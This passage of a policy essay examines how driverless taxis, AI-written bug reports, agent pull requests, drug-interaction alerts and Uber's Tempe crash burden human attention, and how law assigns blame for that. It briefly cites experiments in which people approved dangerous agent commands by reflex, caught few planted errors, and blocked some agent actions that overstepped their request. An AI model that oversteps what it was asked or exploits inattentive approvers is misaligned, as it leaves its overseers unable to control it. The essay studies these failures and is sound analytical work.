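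### When a driverless taxi needs a firefighter

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation blacked out about a third of San Francisco, including traffic lights. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, had 829 driverless taxis in the affected area. They stopped for more than two minutes 1,593 times, according to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed for itself and the city's police, fire and emergency departments. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that the taxis' requests for help overwhelmed the company's systems. City staff then had to deal with some of the stopped taxis.

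| Who lost time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Emergency dispatchers | Made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, lasting 2 hours 36 minutes in total and mostly spent on hold |
| Firefighters at the substation | Had to move a taxi to make room for other crews |
| An ambulance crew | Arrived 40 minutes late because of a stalled taxi |
| Firefighters on the way to another fire | Found a taxi blocking the street, while a dispatcher waited on hold |
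| Public transport passengers | Waited up to 41 minutes behind a stalled taxi |

One dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a call, on a day when the city received about 40% more emergency calls than usual. The city concedes that it can't fully separate the effects of the taxis from the effects of the blackout. Waymo says the taxis drove on by themselves after 96% of the stops, which leaves about 64 stops where somebody may have had to fetch the car.

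The dispatchers' time on the phone was worth about $113 at the US transport department's doubled rate for waiting, which Waymo could easily have paid. But an hourly rate reflects little of the harm done by occupying an emergency service, because most of that harm falls on whoever needs the ambulance.

KALW (2023) reported complaints from San Francisco's fire chief that driverless cars had run through emergency tape and blocked firehouse driveways. At a hearing in March 2026, the city's emergency chief said her responders had become roadside assistance by default, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Waymo replied that it had helped train 1,000 first responders through an online programme, Futurism reports. The training may help crews move a taxi faster, but it also takes up their time.

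Regulators have begun to shift this burden back to the companies. In July 2026, the federal road-safety agency said it had found a pattern of driverless cars interfering with first responders, and demanded that manufacturers fix the problem (Moon, 2026, *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders*). In California, police can now cite the manufacturer for a driverless car's traffic violations (Asperin, 2026, *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'*). As of August, however, companies still had no duty to send anyone to the scene (Conklin, 2026, *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*).

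A law that California's governor signed on 30 September will create that duty from July 2028. SFCTA's *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that companies must let emergency officials move or shut down a car remotely, and must send a local technician when officials ask for one. If a car blocks an emergency vehicle for more than 30 minutes after that request, the company can be fined up to $10,000.

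Even the 40-minute ambulance delay might not have led to that fine. City staff first phoned Waymo at 5:28 pm, so the half hour would have ended at 5:58, and the ambulance may have been moving by then. Fines will also depend heavily on whether the half hour includes time a dispatcher spends on hold.

Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* (2026) criticised the bill in April for prescribing methods instead of setting performance standards. That objection has some force against the law's requirement that remote drivers be in the United States, but less against the fine, which penalises a result and lets the company choose the cheapest way to avoid it.

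### Reports that take minutes to send and hours to read

Maintainers of open-source software, which anyone may use and modify, review reports and code from strangers. Many maintainers are volunteers. One such program, curl, transfers data and has around thirty billion installations in phones, cars and other devices. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, works on it full-time because some companies pay for support.

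The curl project used to run a bug bounty, which paid people who reported security flaws. AI-written reports of non-existent flaws became so common that curl closed the bounty at the end of January 2026. Google has also paused an open-source bounty because most automated submissions weren't valid, according to ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped*.

The reports then became better and more frequent. In April, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that 15% to 16% described a real vulnerability, at least as high a share as before AI tools became common. By May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the rate of 2024, according to *The pressure* (2026). Somebody has to check each claim and judge how serious it is. If the flaw is real, they also have to write a fix, find out when the flaw first appeared and explain it to the public. Stenberg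 was spending nearly all his days on this work, and his wife had begun to worry about his hours.

Maintainers also receive code from agents, usually as pull requests. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) cites GitHub, the main site for sharing code, as saying that agents were opening more than 17 million a month in June 2026. Many of those belong to teams that chose to use agents, so the figure doesn't measure the burden on maintainers who didn't.

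*An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) looked for that burden in 10,000 popular projects by counting pull requests that maintainers had marked as "slop", meaning low-value AI output, in a title or label. It found 1,786, with the monthly count rising from 62 in January 2026 to 335 in July. Only 76 projects had any, and two of them had 42% of the total. The count is surely too low, because it leaves out bad submissions that maintainers closed without marking them as slop.

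Agents' code can be useful. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) examined 33,707 pull requests from agents and found that projects accepted 28.3% almost instantly. But agents often abandoned a submission after a maintainer gave feedback that called for judgment. A maintainer who explains a problem to a human newcomer may gain a future colleague, but the time she spends explaining it to an agent is wasted if the agent abandons the work.

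### Why senders send too much

In both cases, the people who send out the agent save their own attention and use up someone else's. Some invented figures show how this leads to too many security reports. Suppose finding a real vulnerability is worth $1,000 in total, including $100 in reputation for the sender. Reading a report takes $60 worth of a maintainer's time, whether or not the report is correct. Writing one used to take $50 worth of the sender's effort, but an agent can now do it for $2.

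A report written by an agent is worth sending if its chance of being right, multiplied by $1,000, exceeds the combined cost of $62, which requires a chance above 6.2%. But the sender compares that chance multiplied by $100 with a cost of $2, and so sends any report with a chance above 2%.

| Cost of writing the report | Worth sending above | Sender sends above | Sender sends above, with a $500 bounty |
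|---|---|---|---|
| $50 of the sender's effort | 11% | 50% | 8% |
| $2 for an agent | 6.2% | 2% | 0.3% |

When reports took effort to write, people sent too few, and a bounty corrected this quite well. With an agent, the same bounty makes it worth sending a report that has one chance in 300 of being right. Treude and Baltes report that the maintainers of Ghostty, a terminal program, similarly wrote when introducing a stricter policy that agents had "eliminated the natural effort-based backpressure" on poor code contributions.

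By this calculation, curl's average report, with a 15% chance of describing a vulnerability, was well worth reading. But the maintainers were overwhelmed, and $60 covers the full cost of reading a report only if they have time to spare. If each report also displaces $150 worth of other work, it is worth reading only if its chance of describing a vulnerability is above 21%. In June, Stenberg wrote in *Do excellent vulnerability reports* (2026) that the volume of reports had left curl with fewer new features than its maintainers wanted.

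A taxi company faces a similar temptation, because it has to pay a technician to wait for cars to break down but pays nothing when a dispatcher waits on hold.

### What the remedies do to honest senders

A remedy that discourages careless senders can also discourage careful ones.

| Remedy | Effect on a careless sender | Effect on an honest sender |
|---|---|---|
| Fee for each report | Pays every time | Pays every time too |
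| Deposit, returned if the report is good | Usually loses it | Usually gets it back |
| Cap on submissions | Has to choose, or open another account | Has to wait if she has several good ones |
| Label for AI-assisted work | Can leave it off | May meet prejudice |
| Duty to review first | Has to do some work, or pretend to | Does work she would probably have done anyway |
| Closed to strangers | Can't send anything | Can't send anything |

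Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash (2006), in *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication*, compare charges and deposits for unwanted messages. They argue that a tax on every message can block valuable ones and still let harmful ones through. They prefer an "attention bond", where the recipient sets a sum that a stranger must risk to get a first message delivered.

In the example without a bounty, a fee of $4.20 would raise the sender's threshold from 2% to the right level of 6.2%. A deposit of about $4.50, which the maintainer keeps if the report is wrong, would do the same. A careful researcher who is right 80% of the time would pay $4.20 per report under the fee but lose about 90 cents per report on average under the deposit.

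Neither sum comes close to paying for $60 of reading. A $60 fee would, but people would then send only reports with more than a 62% chance of being right, and most useful reports would never arrive. Deterring junk and paying maintainers for their time therefore require very different prices. Even a small fee could also keep out a teenager who has found a real flaw but has no bank card.

Deposits might also lead to more appeals, because senders would lose money when their reports were rejected, and each appeal would take up more of the maintainers' time. Early in 2026, someone who had reported a bug to curl appealed against its decision that the bug wasn't a vulnerability. MITRE, which oversees the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, asked curl for its reasons three times between February and June before agreeing with curl.

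Caps restrict requests without charging for them. GitHub lets maintainers limit how many pull requests an outsider may have open at once, with exemptions for people they trust. This resembles an interruption budget, except that it applies to each sender and leaves the total unlimited. Raskin and colleagues counted pull requests from 1,074 accounts, most of which had sent only one. Even a lifetime limit of one per account would have let through 60% of those pull requests.

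Throughout July 2026, curl accepted vulnerability reports only from customers with support contracts, as it had announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026). In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), Stenberg describes the maintainers' immediate relief and their return to work they enjoyed. They feared that a large number of reports would arrive at once in August. Only seven came in the first week, and one described a real, minor vulnerability, according to Stenberg's weekly letter of 8 August 2026. At the earlier rate, July alone would have brought about 30. Some senders may have lost interest, in which case a few real flaws could have gone unreported.

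No company bought a support contract to get around the pause. Stenberg concludes that commercial users weren't worried. They may also have expected someone else to pay, since every user benefits when one customer gets a flaw fixed.

Labels depend on honesty. In a talk reported by LWN, a news site about open-source software, Stenberg said he had asked people to declare whether they used AI. This worked for three or four reports, then people stopped admitting it. He also tried banning people, but they could come back with a new account. Raskin and colleagues found that senders had disclosed AI use in only 14% of the pull requests marked as slop. A maintainer who treats labelled work more harshly gives honest people a reason to leave the label off. Taxis are easier to regulate in this respect because the city can see whose car is blocking the road.

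Requiring senders to review an agent's work before submitting it makes them spend the attention that the agent saved them. LLVM, a large project that makes programming tools, bans agents from acting in its spaces without human approval. But people can approve by reflex, as most of the testers did in Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands. Stenberg asks for a first paragraph in which a human briefly explains the problem, which is harder to fake than approval. He also wants a reproducer, a small program that triggers the flaw, because otherwise the maintainers have to write one. Agents now produce reproducers easily, so including one no longer shows that the sender made an effort, but it still saves the maintainers work.

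Software can also help with sorting. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* describes a program that predicts which agent submissions will take the most effort to review, using clues such as their size and the types of file they change. The 20% of submissions it flags include 69% of the most demanding ones. The program doesn't predict value, though, and a large contribution can be worth the effort. A project that rejected everything the program flagged would lose some of its best submissions.

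Many projects restrict who may contribute. Ghostty automatically closes pull requests from people for whom no maintainer has vouched, and the web browser project Ladybird accepts code only from its maintainers. OpenAI takes no outside code for its coding agent, Codex. In the 50 documents that Treude and Baltes reviewed, projects reported adopting restrictions more often than any other response, but nobody had measured whether restrictions or the alternatives improve review. Treude and Baltes also warn that restrictions may prevent newcomers from earning trust through visible contributions, as they used to.

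### When agents help the people they burden

Agents can also save third parties trouble. Every crash that a driverless taxi avoids spares an ambulance crew a trip. By January 2026, before the quality of the reports sent to curl improved, Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to fixes, according to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. A researcher at Anthropic later used the company's scanning service to find one of the worst curl flaws in a long time. It could have let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine, although Stenberg thinks a successful attack was unlikely.

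In late October, a curl maintainer signed the project up for that service. On 5 November, the service sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg gives the results in *curl on OSS-Scanner*.

| What the maintainers concluded | Number of claims |
|---|---|
| A real vulnerability, though a minor one | 5 |
| An ordinary bug | 36 |
| No bug | 3 |
| Wrong, with a fix that would have created the flaw it described | 1 |

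The service identified a real problem in 41 of the 45 cases, an impressive result. But the maintainers had to work out which five mattered for security, and many of the bugs had probably never affected a user. Some suggested fixes were almost right, but more often a person had to read a long report and write the fix.

The maintainers signed up for the scanner, and Stenberg says they may stop using it if the findings stay this trivial. But their choice is limited, because he expects that other people with similar tools would have found the same problems and reported them separately. He also rejects the common advice to ignore AI-written reports, because that would leave curl's users exposed to real flaws.

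An agent can also take over some of the reading. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) finds that AI reviewers reduce the mental load on maintainers. Contributors sent more pull requests in the first few months after a project adopted an AI reviewer, but later sent fewer than contributors to comparable projects without one. They also delegated more of their submissions to agents, which made it harder for maintainers to judge what a contribution was worth.

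All this is a good reason not to ban agents' reports, but who should pay for reading them is still an open question, because the benefits are spread over billions of devices while a few people do the work. Companies that profit from curl could fund more maintainers, as Stenberg has asked them to. That would relieve the team without turning away any honest reports.

Since 26 October, the curl project has handled minor and moderate vulnerabilities in the open so that anyone can help assess and fix them. Stenberg admits that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit a flaw before users receive the fix.

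The maintainers' decisions also take up other people's attention. Whenever curl publishes a vulnerability, security teams around the world have to check their systems and install updates. Stenberg says curl's maintainers neither see nor feel this work, so he wants them to stop issuing alerts for flaws that would almost never harm anyone.

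## Who is blamed when attention fails

Curl's maintainers can decide for themselves to issue fewer alerts. A company that sells warning software to hospitals may be afraid to do the same, because a patient could sue over a warning that never appeared. The company's fear of a lawsuit then determines how much of doctors' attention the software takes up, though the doctors didn't write the list of warnings and often can't change it.

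### Why drug-alert vendors warn so much

*Too Many Alerts, Too Much Liability* (Ridgely and Greenberg, 2012) traces this process in American software that warns doctors about dangerous drug combinations. Vendors' lawyers tell them that omitting an interaction could give rise to a legal claim, so vendors include almost everything. Hospitals might want to trim the list, but their contracts with vendors stop them from changing the severity of a warning. Many contracts also contain "hold harmless" clauses, which protect the vendor even when the hospital has followed the vendor's instructions exactly.

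In one study that Ridgely and Greenberg cite, 11% of prescriptions triggered an alert, and clinicians went ahead with 88% of those orders. In other studies, clinicians overrode 89% of alerts. When researchers asked about alerts as they appeared, clinicians called only one in nine helpful.

If the 11% and 88% figures held in the same hospital, 1,000 prescriptions would produce 110 alerts and 97 overrides. Most of those overrides may be sensible, but the software records every one. If a patient is later harmed, the patient's lawyer can show a jury the warning the doctor dismissed. Ridgely and Greenberg call this a "Catch-22", because doctors can't attend to every warning, and the system keeps evidence of the ones they ignored.

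American courts expect doctors to use their own judgement, whatever the software shows them. Under the "learned intermediary" doctrine, a drug company meets its duty to patients by warning the doctor who prescribes the drug. Ridgely and Greenberg think alert vendors would probably get similar protection. A warning would then shift responsibility from the vendor to the doctor, even if she had no time to read it.

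Liability can lead a vendor to show a doctor a warning that isn't worth her time. Suppose, using invented figures, that a rare combination of drugs causes a $200,000 injury once in a million prescriptions, or 20 cents' worth of harm per prescription. If the doctor's time is worth $150 an hour, the ten seconds she needs to read the warning cost 42 cents, so the warning isn't worth showing even if she always heeds it. But if the vendor has a 5% chance of having to pay for an injury it didn't warn about, leaving the warning out costs it one cent per prescription. Showing the warning costs the vendor nothing, so the vendor shows it.

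### A fear with few cases behind it

Ridgely and Greenberg searched legal databases for the widely feared drug-interaction lawsuits. One national collection of verdicts and settlements had 22 results for drug interactions, of which perhaps six to eight were malpractice claims over an interaction. Another had four results, none of them relevant, although it had more than 10,000 for medical malpractice. Broader searches for verdicts involving alert software or electronic prescribing found no drug-interaction cases. At that time, no court had applied product liability, the law on defective goods, to computer software.

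The doctors' fear was slightly better founded than the vendors'. In two Louisiana cases, courts found that a doctor had fallen short by not considering warnings in a standard reference book. Ridgely and Greenberg infer that a doctor who ignored the same warning on a screen would be even more likely to lose.

The lack of cases doesn't prove that the risk was small, because few hospitals had good alert software yet and the databases may have missed many settlements. A single case can also change a profession without setting a legal precedent. In the 1980s, the death of a patient named Libby Zion led to a malpractice suit over a drug interaction, and the controversy prompted New York to limit trainee doctors' working hours.

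Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues argued in 2011 that vendors could narrow their warnings without a high risk of litigation. They also wanted stronger government regulation, and international guidelines that would highlight the most important warnings. Their legal argument is plausible, but reassurance alone may not change what vendors do. In the example above, if the vendor's legal risk fell by nine-tenths, omitting the warning would still cost it a tenth of a cent, so it would also need some reason to take the doctor's 42 cents into account.

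Hospitals could give vendors a reason to limit warnings by refusing to buy products that issue too many. Courts could give them another. Ridgely and Greenberg point out in a footnote that a patient might sue over excessive warnings, arguing that they are a design defect because they make the whole system useless for safety. They conclude that nobody knows whether these claims or failure-to-warn claims are the greater risk for vendors.

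Their preferred remedy is a national list of the interactions that matter, endorsed by medical associations. If enough doctors and hospitals adopted the list, courts would treat following it as part of the standard of care, and vendors could drop other warnings more safely. All prescribing software in the Netherlands already used a national database of interactions. Hoffman and Podgurski (2012), in *Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts*, object to a list of combinations that doctors must always avoid. They want each alert to give the size of the risk, the evidence and what to do about it, so that doctors can decide for themselves. They also suggest using data on alerts' accuracy as evidence in malpractice cases. A doctor could then show that the alert she dismissed was usually wrong, though the same data would hurt a doctor who had dismissed a reliable one.

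### One second in Tempe

Uber's engineers worried about false alarms and built a test car that warned its driver too late. On the evening of 18 March 2018, the car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, when it struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates such accidents to prevent others, not to assign legal fault. The timeline below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

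| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The car's sensors detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The software switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" |
| 1.2 | It predicted a collision and began a one-second wait, without alerting Vasquez |
| About 1 | Vasquez looked up at the road |
| 0.2 | The wait ended, an alarm sounded and the car began a plan to slow gradually |
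| 0.02 | Vasquez turned the wheel |

Uber called the one-second wait "action suppression". It gave the software time to check that the hazard was real and the driver time to take over. Uber told investigators it feared that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. At 43 mph, the car travelled about 63 feet during that second.

If the danger remained after the wait, the car would brake hard only if it could avoid the collision within limits that Uber had set. Otherwise it would sound an alarm and slow down gently, even if braking hard would have made the crash less severe. The design gave great weight to avoiding unnecessary emergency stops. It ignored the demand on the driver's attention because it assumed that she would be watching the whole time anyway.

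The car probably would have hit Herzberg even without the one-second wait. Even with full braking, it needed about two seconds to stop. If it had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, within Uber's limits, it would have hit her at roughly 35 mph instead of 39. Earlier failures mattered more. Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing. Uber also hadn't designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

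Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in automatic braking, because the Volvo and Uber radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. Its braking system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three.

### A second employee, and then one

Uber used to put two people in each test car. One watched the road, while the other recorded anything unusual on a laptop. In autumn 2017, about five months before the crash, the company gave both jobs to the driver, who made notes on a tablet. Uber said this let it put more test cars on the road. The NTSB concluded that the change removed a safeguard and gave the driver more to do.

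Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she spent 34% of her driving time looking down towards where she had put it. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023) reports that her lawyers said she was looking at a work messaging program and that the show was playing on another phone. The NTSB found that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

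It also found that people are very poor at watching automated systems for failures and get worse as failures become rarer. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. Vasquez had completed it 73 times in automated mode, so long uneventful stretches were normal for her. Uber had cameras pointing at its drivers but rarely checked the recordings. In the 11 months to February 2018, it caught 18 drivers breaking its phone rule, retrained nine and dismissed nine. Uber therefore knew before the crash that some of its drivers looked at their phones, but it still kept only one person in each car.

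When Uber resumed testing that December, it put two people in each car again and installed a camera system that raised an alert whenever the driver looked away for several seconds. It also removed the one-second wait. Uber reported no increase in needless hard braking, but these tests ran at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, so they provide little evidence about false alarms at 45 mph.

The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes, along with Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

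Prosecutors divided the responsibility differently. In March 2019, an Arizona county attorney found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and recommended further investigation of Vasquez (Meyer, 2019, *Uber Cleared Over Arizona Pedestrian's Self-Driving Car Death*). Prosecutors later charged her with negligent homicide, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. Maricopa County Superior Court sentenced her to three years of supervised probation and made her liable for the victims' economic losses, in an amount to be settled later (*Sentencing Order*, 2023).

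| | What they decided | What it cost them |
|---|---|---|
| Uber | The one-second wait, one driver per car, no Volvo braking | A settlement with Herzberg's family and the end of its Arizona tests |
| Vasquez | To look at a phone instead of the road | Her job, a criminal conviction, probation and restitution |
| Herzberg | To cross away from a crosswalk | Her life |

The prosecutor and the defense lawyer at Vasquez's sentencing could both be right. The prosecutor said that she had "one job and one job only". Her lawyer replied that with a single employee in the car, a crash was "not a question of if but when".

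### The moral crumple zone

When an automated system fails, the blame can fall on a person who had only limited control over it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology, at the expense of the nearest human operator.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. News reports blamed the operators for shutting off the emergency cooling pumps. But the control room had no direct gauge for the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators had inferred it from another tank, which misled them. Elish argues that a moral crumple zone is more than a scapegoat, because the design of the system and its rules push blame towards the operator. For example, regulators treat an aircraft's autopilot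 as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so if the pilot then fails, only the pilot is officially at fault.

Not every accident follows this pattern. In the 1980s, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while showing its operators that it had delivered no dose. By the time the public heard about the overdoses, investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer's software.

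Part of Elish's description of a crumple zone fits drug alerts well. Doctors can't control how many warnings they receive, and the vendor's contract, the list and the override record all shift responsibility to them. But doctors do control the prescription, and Ridgely and Greenberg found almost no cases in which a court had blamed a doctor for overriding an alert.

Tempe is a harder test because Vasquez was negligent. Elish wrote about the crash before prosecutors had charged anyone, and asked whether it was reasonable to give a person that role at all. Her definition covers responsibility "misattributed" to someone with limited control, which doesn't fully describe Vasquez, who could have put her phone away and probably saved Herzberg's life. The technology was blamed too. Uber stopped testing, Arizona's governor barred it from resuming there, and the NTSB criticised the company at length.

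Another trained employee who watched the road that night would probably have avoided the crash, so Vasquez deserves blame for looking away. But over tens of thousands of trips with one bored person per car, somebody was likely to look away at the wrong moment. Uber deserves blame for that risk, and would have deserved it even if Vasquez had looked up in time. The same comparison suggests much less blame for a doctor who misses the one important alert among 110, since most colleagues would have missed it too.

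The overseer's guilt doesn't reduce Uber's, since blame isn't a fixed amount to be divided between them. But she was convicted of a crime, while Uber, which had decided how much to rely on her attention, was never prosecuted.

The logs of coding agents could lead to the same result. If one of the dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers approved had been real, the log would have shown that a person approved it, but probably not that it was her sixtieth approval prompt that day.

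### What European law requires of companies

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the companies that set the price of attention. These duties cover "high-risk" systems, such as software that assesses people's creditworthiness or selects job applicants. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, stay aware of the tendency to trust them too much, override them and stop them. Article 26 requires operators to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Companies that break these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower).

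Neither article limits how many decisions one person may review in an hour or specifies what share of errors she must catch. Article 26 also leaves operators free to organise their own staff. A bank could give one well-trained employee 400 loan decisions a day to review and argue that it had supported her properly.

The Act does set a minimum number of people in one case. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. An operator of such a system couldn't do what Uber did and remove the second person to save money.

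Operators must also keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months. As with drug alerts, the logs could become evidence against the overseer, but they could also be evidence against her employer if they show that she had eight seconds per case.

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that Regulation 2026/1744 moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems in the Act's listed fields, such as lending. The regulation did not change the content of the oversight duties in those fields. The deadline for AI built into certain regulated products is August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year of full effect. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls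 the amendments "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*. For overseers, the delay matters more than the wording, because for another year a bank that overloads its reviewers breaks neither article.

The EU's revised product liability rules apply sooner. They cover products, including software, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. In some circumstances they can presume a defect, for instance if the manufacturer withholds that evidence.

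Under one provision that bears directly on moral crumple zones, a manufacturer still owes the victim full compensation when a defect and another person's mistake together cause the harm. Suppose a car on sale in the EU had a defect like the one in Tempe and killed someone while its driver looked away. The manufacturer couldn't reduce the family's compensation by blaming the driver. It could still try to recover part of the money from the driver under national law, and a court could reduce the compensation if the victim was also at fault.

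Stricter liability might encourage vendors to warn even more, as it did with drug interactions. To prevent this, the directive's preamble states that a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. Courts must also consider how people will foreseeably use a product. A patient's lawyer could argue that doctors will foreseeably ignore the hundredth alert, which is the design-defect argument in Ridgely and Greenberg's footnote. No court has yet had the chance to rule on this argument, but if a European court accepted it, vendors would finally have to account for the harm done by needless warnings.

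The liability rules cover death, injury, damage to property and some loss of data, but not purely financial losses. They also apply mainly to manufacturers, so they may not cover an operator that merely gives its reviewers too many cases. The European Commission had proposed separate rules to help people sue over harm from AI when someone was at fault, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. Neither the AI Act's oversight duties nor the liability rules would help the passenger with the $100 legroom claim, because a refund agent isn't a high-risk system and she has lost only money.

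### When a human overseer makes a bad system acceptable

A duty to provide human oversight can even make matters worse, as the policy scholar Ben Green argued in 2022. He reviewed 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms used by governments. His argument runs as follows:

1. The policies rely on people to notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes.
2. Experiments suggest that people mostly can't do this reliably.
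3. The policies therefore give little protection, but they make it look safe to use a flawed algorithm.
4. When the algorithm does harm, agencies and vendors can blame the person who was supposed to be overseeing it.

At the time of the Tempe crash, Arizona asked companies fewer questions about a test car's safety if a person was in it. According to the NTSB, an order of 1 March 2018 required companies testing cars with nobody inside to state in writing that the cars met federal safety standards and could bring themselves to a reasonably safe state if the automation failed. Companies with a person in the car were exempt, so Uber, which had Vasquez in its car, didn't submit a statement. The state had no process for checking the statements it received, so one from Uber might not have changed anything.

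Green's argument is weakest in its general claim about what people can't do. In Yan's experiment, people who saw clear, plain-language prompts blocked 60% of the actions that overstepped, and most studies of computerised alerts find that they improve prescribing. Removing the human reviewer could also leave a rejected loan applicant with nobody authorised to reverse the decision. How well oversight works seems to depend heavily on the number of requests, their wording and the time available, all of which the developer or operator controls.

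Green's remedy allows for this because it still permits human oversight. Before agencies adopt an algorithm, he wants them to show that its use is appropriate and that evidence supports the kind of oversight they propose. He then wants the public to be able to review the plan and reject it. Under such a rule, Uber would have had to show that one person could stay alert through hours of uneventful driving, and any phone violations it had already recorded would have counted against it.

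Regulators could read a similar requirement into the AI Act, since Article 14 says that people must be able to oversee a system "effectively". If a bank's reviewers caught only 14% of the errors planted to test them, as Anthropic's testers did, the bank would struggle to call its oversight effective and would have to give them fewer cases or more time. But the Act doesn't expressly require operators to run such a test, and a bank that never runs one will have no bad result to explain.

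## Arguments over who should set the price

Europe's AI Act requires companies to support their overseers, but it sets no limit on how many requests one person may have to answer. Somebody still has to decide how much of a person's attention a possible mistake is worth. There are serious arguments for giving that decision to the person interrupted, the operator, the developer or a public body.

### The person interrupted

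1. The price of attention should match what an interruption really costs.
2. Only the person interrupted knows that cost.
3. Whoever knows the cost should set the price.
4. The person interrupted should therefore set it.

The person overseeing an agent is certainly the best judge of some of the disruption a prompt causes. Only she can tell that it arrived while she was holding a column of figures in her head. But the agent has to weigh that disruption against the harm her answer might prevent, and people judge their own oversight badly. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants stayed confident even when they had run tests and inspected the output without producing the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a defect.

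Yan also found that people who write their own rules don't seem to protect themselves better. Among the first 94 participants, before Yan recruited extra people for the rules group, those who wrote rules blocked 25 percentage points fewer unrequested actions than those who decided on every action. Only 16 of the 94 had written rules, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 40 points.

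A person who knows the cost may still misreport it. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) describes a town that wants to build a park on land with 1,000 owners. Each owner values their plot at $8,000, and the town would pay $10,000 for it. Under a "property rule", nobody can take the land without paying the price its owner names. Owners who guess what the town would pay may hold out for more, and the park may never get built.

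A refunds clerk with the same right over her attention could also hold out for a high price. If her review saves the airline $20, she could ask for $19, however little the interruption burdens her. If the airline only enters her figure in the agent's settings and pays her nothing extra, a high figure still means fewer interruptions for her, and it harms passengers whose cases no longer reach her.

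The alternative is a "liability rule", under which an outside authority sets the price and the owner has to accept it. The US transport department's hourly value of time could serve as that price. Using it would stop the clerk from exaggerating, but would undercharge for interrupting her in the middle of a difficult claim.

### The operator

1. The operator pays for the time its agents take up.
2. It answers for their mistakes.
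3. Whoever bears both costs has good reason to balance them.
4. The operator should therefore set the price.

An airline pays its clerks for their time, but it doesn't pay a passenger for waiting or a hotel receptionist for ten minutes of her time. Its clerks' exhaustion might cost it money indirectly, because if reviewing an agent's cases is miserable work, clerks will demand higher wages or leave, and a sensible employer will lighten the load. That works when people can tell in advance how tiring a job is and can easily find another, so it works less well for someone whose employer gives her eight agents to oversee in a job she already has.

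The operator also answers for only some of its agents' mistakes. *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a working paper from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that lawsuits do little for people who can't afford a lawyer, or for harms that are large in total but too small for any one victim to sue over. If an airline's agent wrongly refused 10,000 claims of $100 each, passengers would lose $1 million, and hardly any would find it worth hiring a lawyer.

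Even an operator that bears both costs may balance them badly, because the manager who configures the agent may have a containment target to meet.

A better reason to give operators authority is that they control the overseer's working conditions. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory to argue that companies treat users as a safety mechanism without giving them the means to act as one. To step in effectively, a user has to understand the agent, see what it is doing and be able to redirect it in time. The operator largely decides whether the user has the time, training and authority to do this. This supports giving operators duties as well as the power to set the price.

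### The cheapest cost avoider

Coleman (2005) explains in *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents* that the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, in his 1970 book, asked what a society should do about accidents in general, instead of who had wronged whom in a particular one. Part of his answer was to minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. To do that, the law should place the cost of an accident on the "cheapest cost avoider", whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. If nobody can tell who that is, Calabresi and Melamed would place the cost on whoever can most easily pay someone else to prevent the harm.

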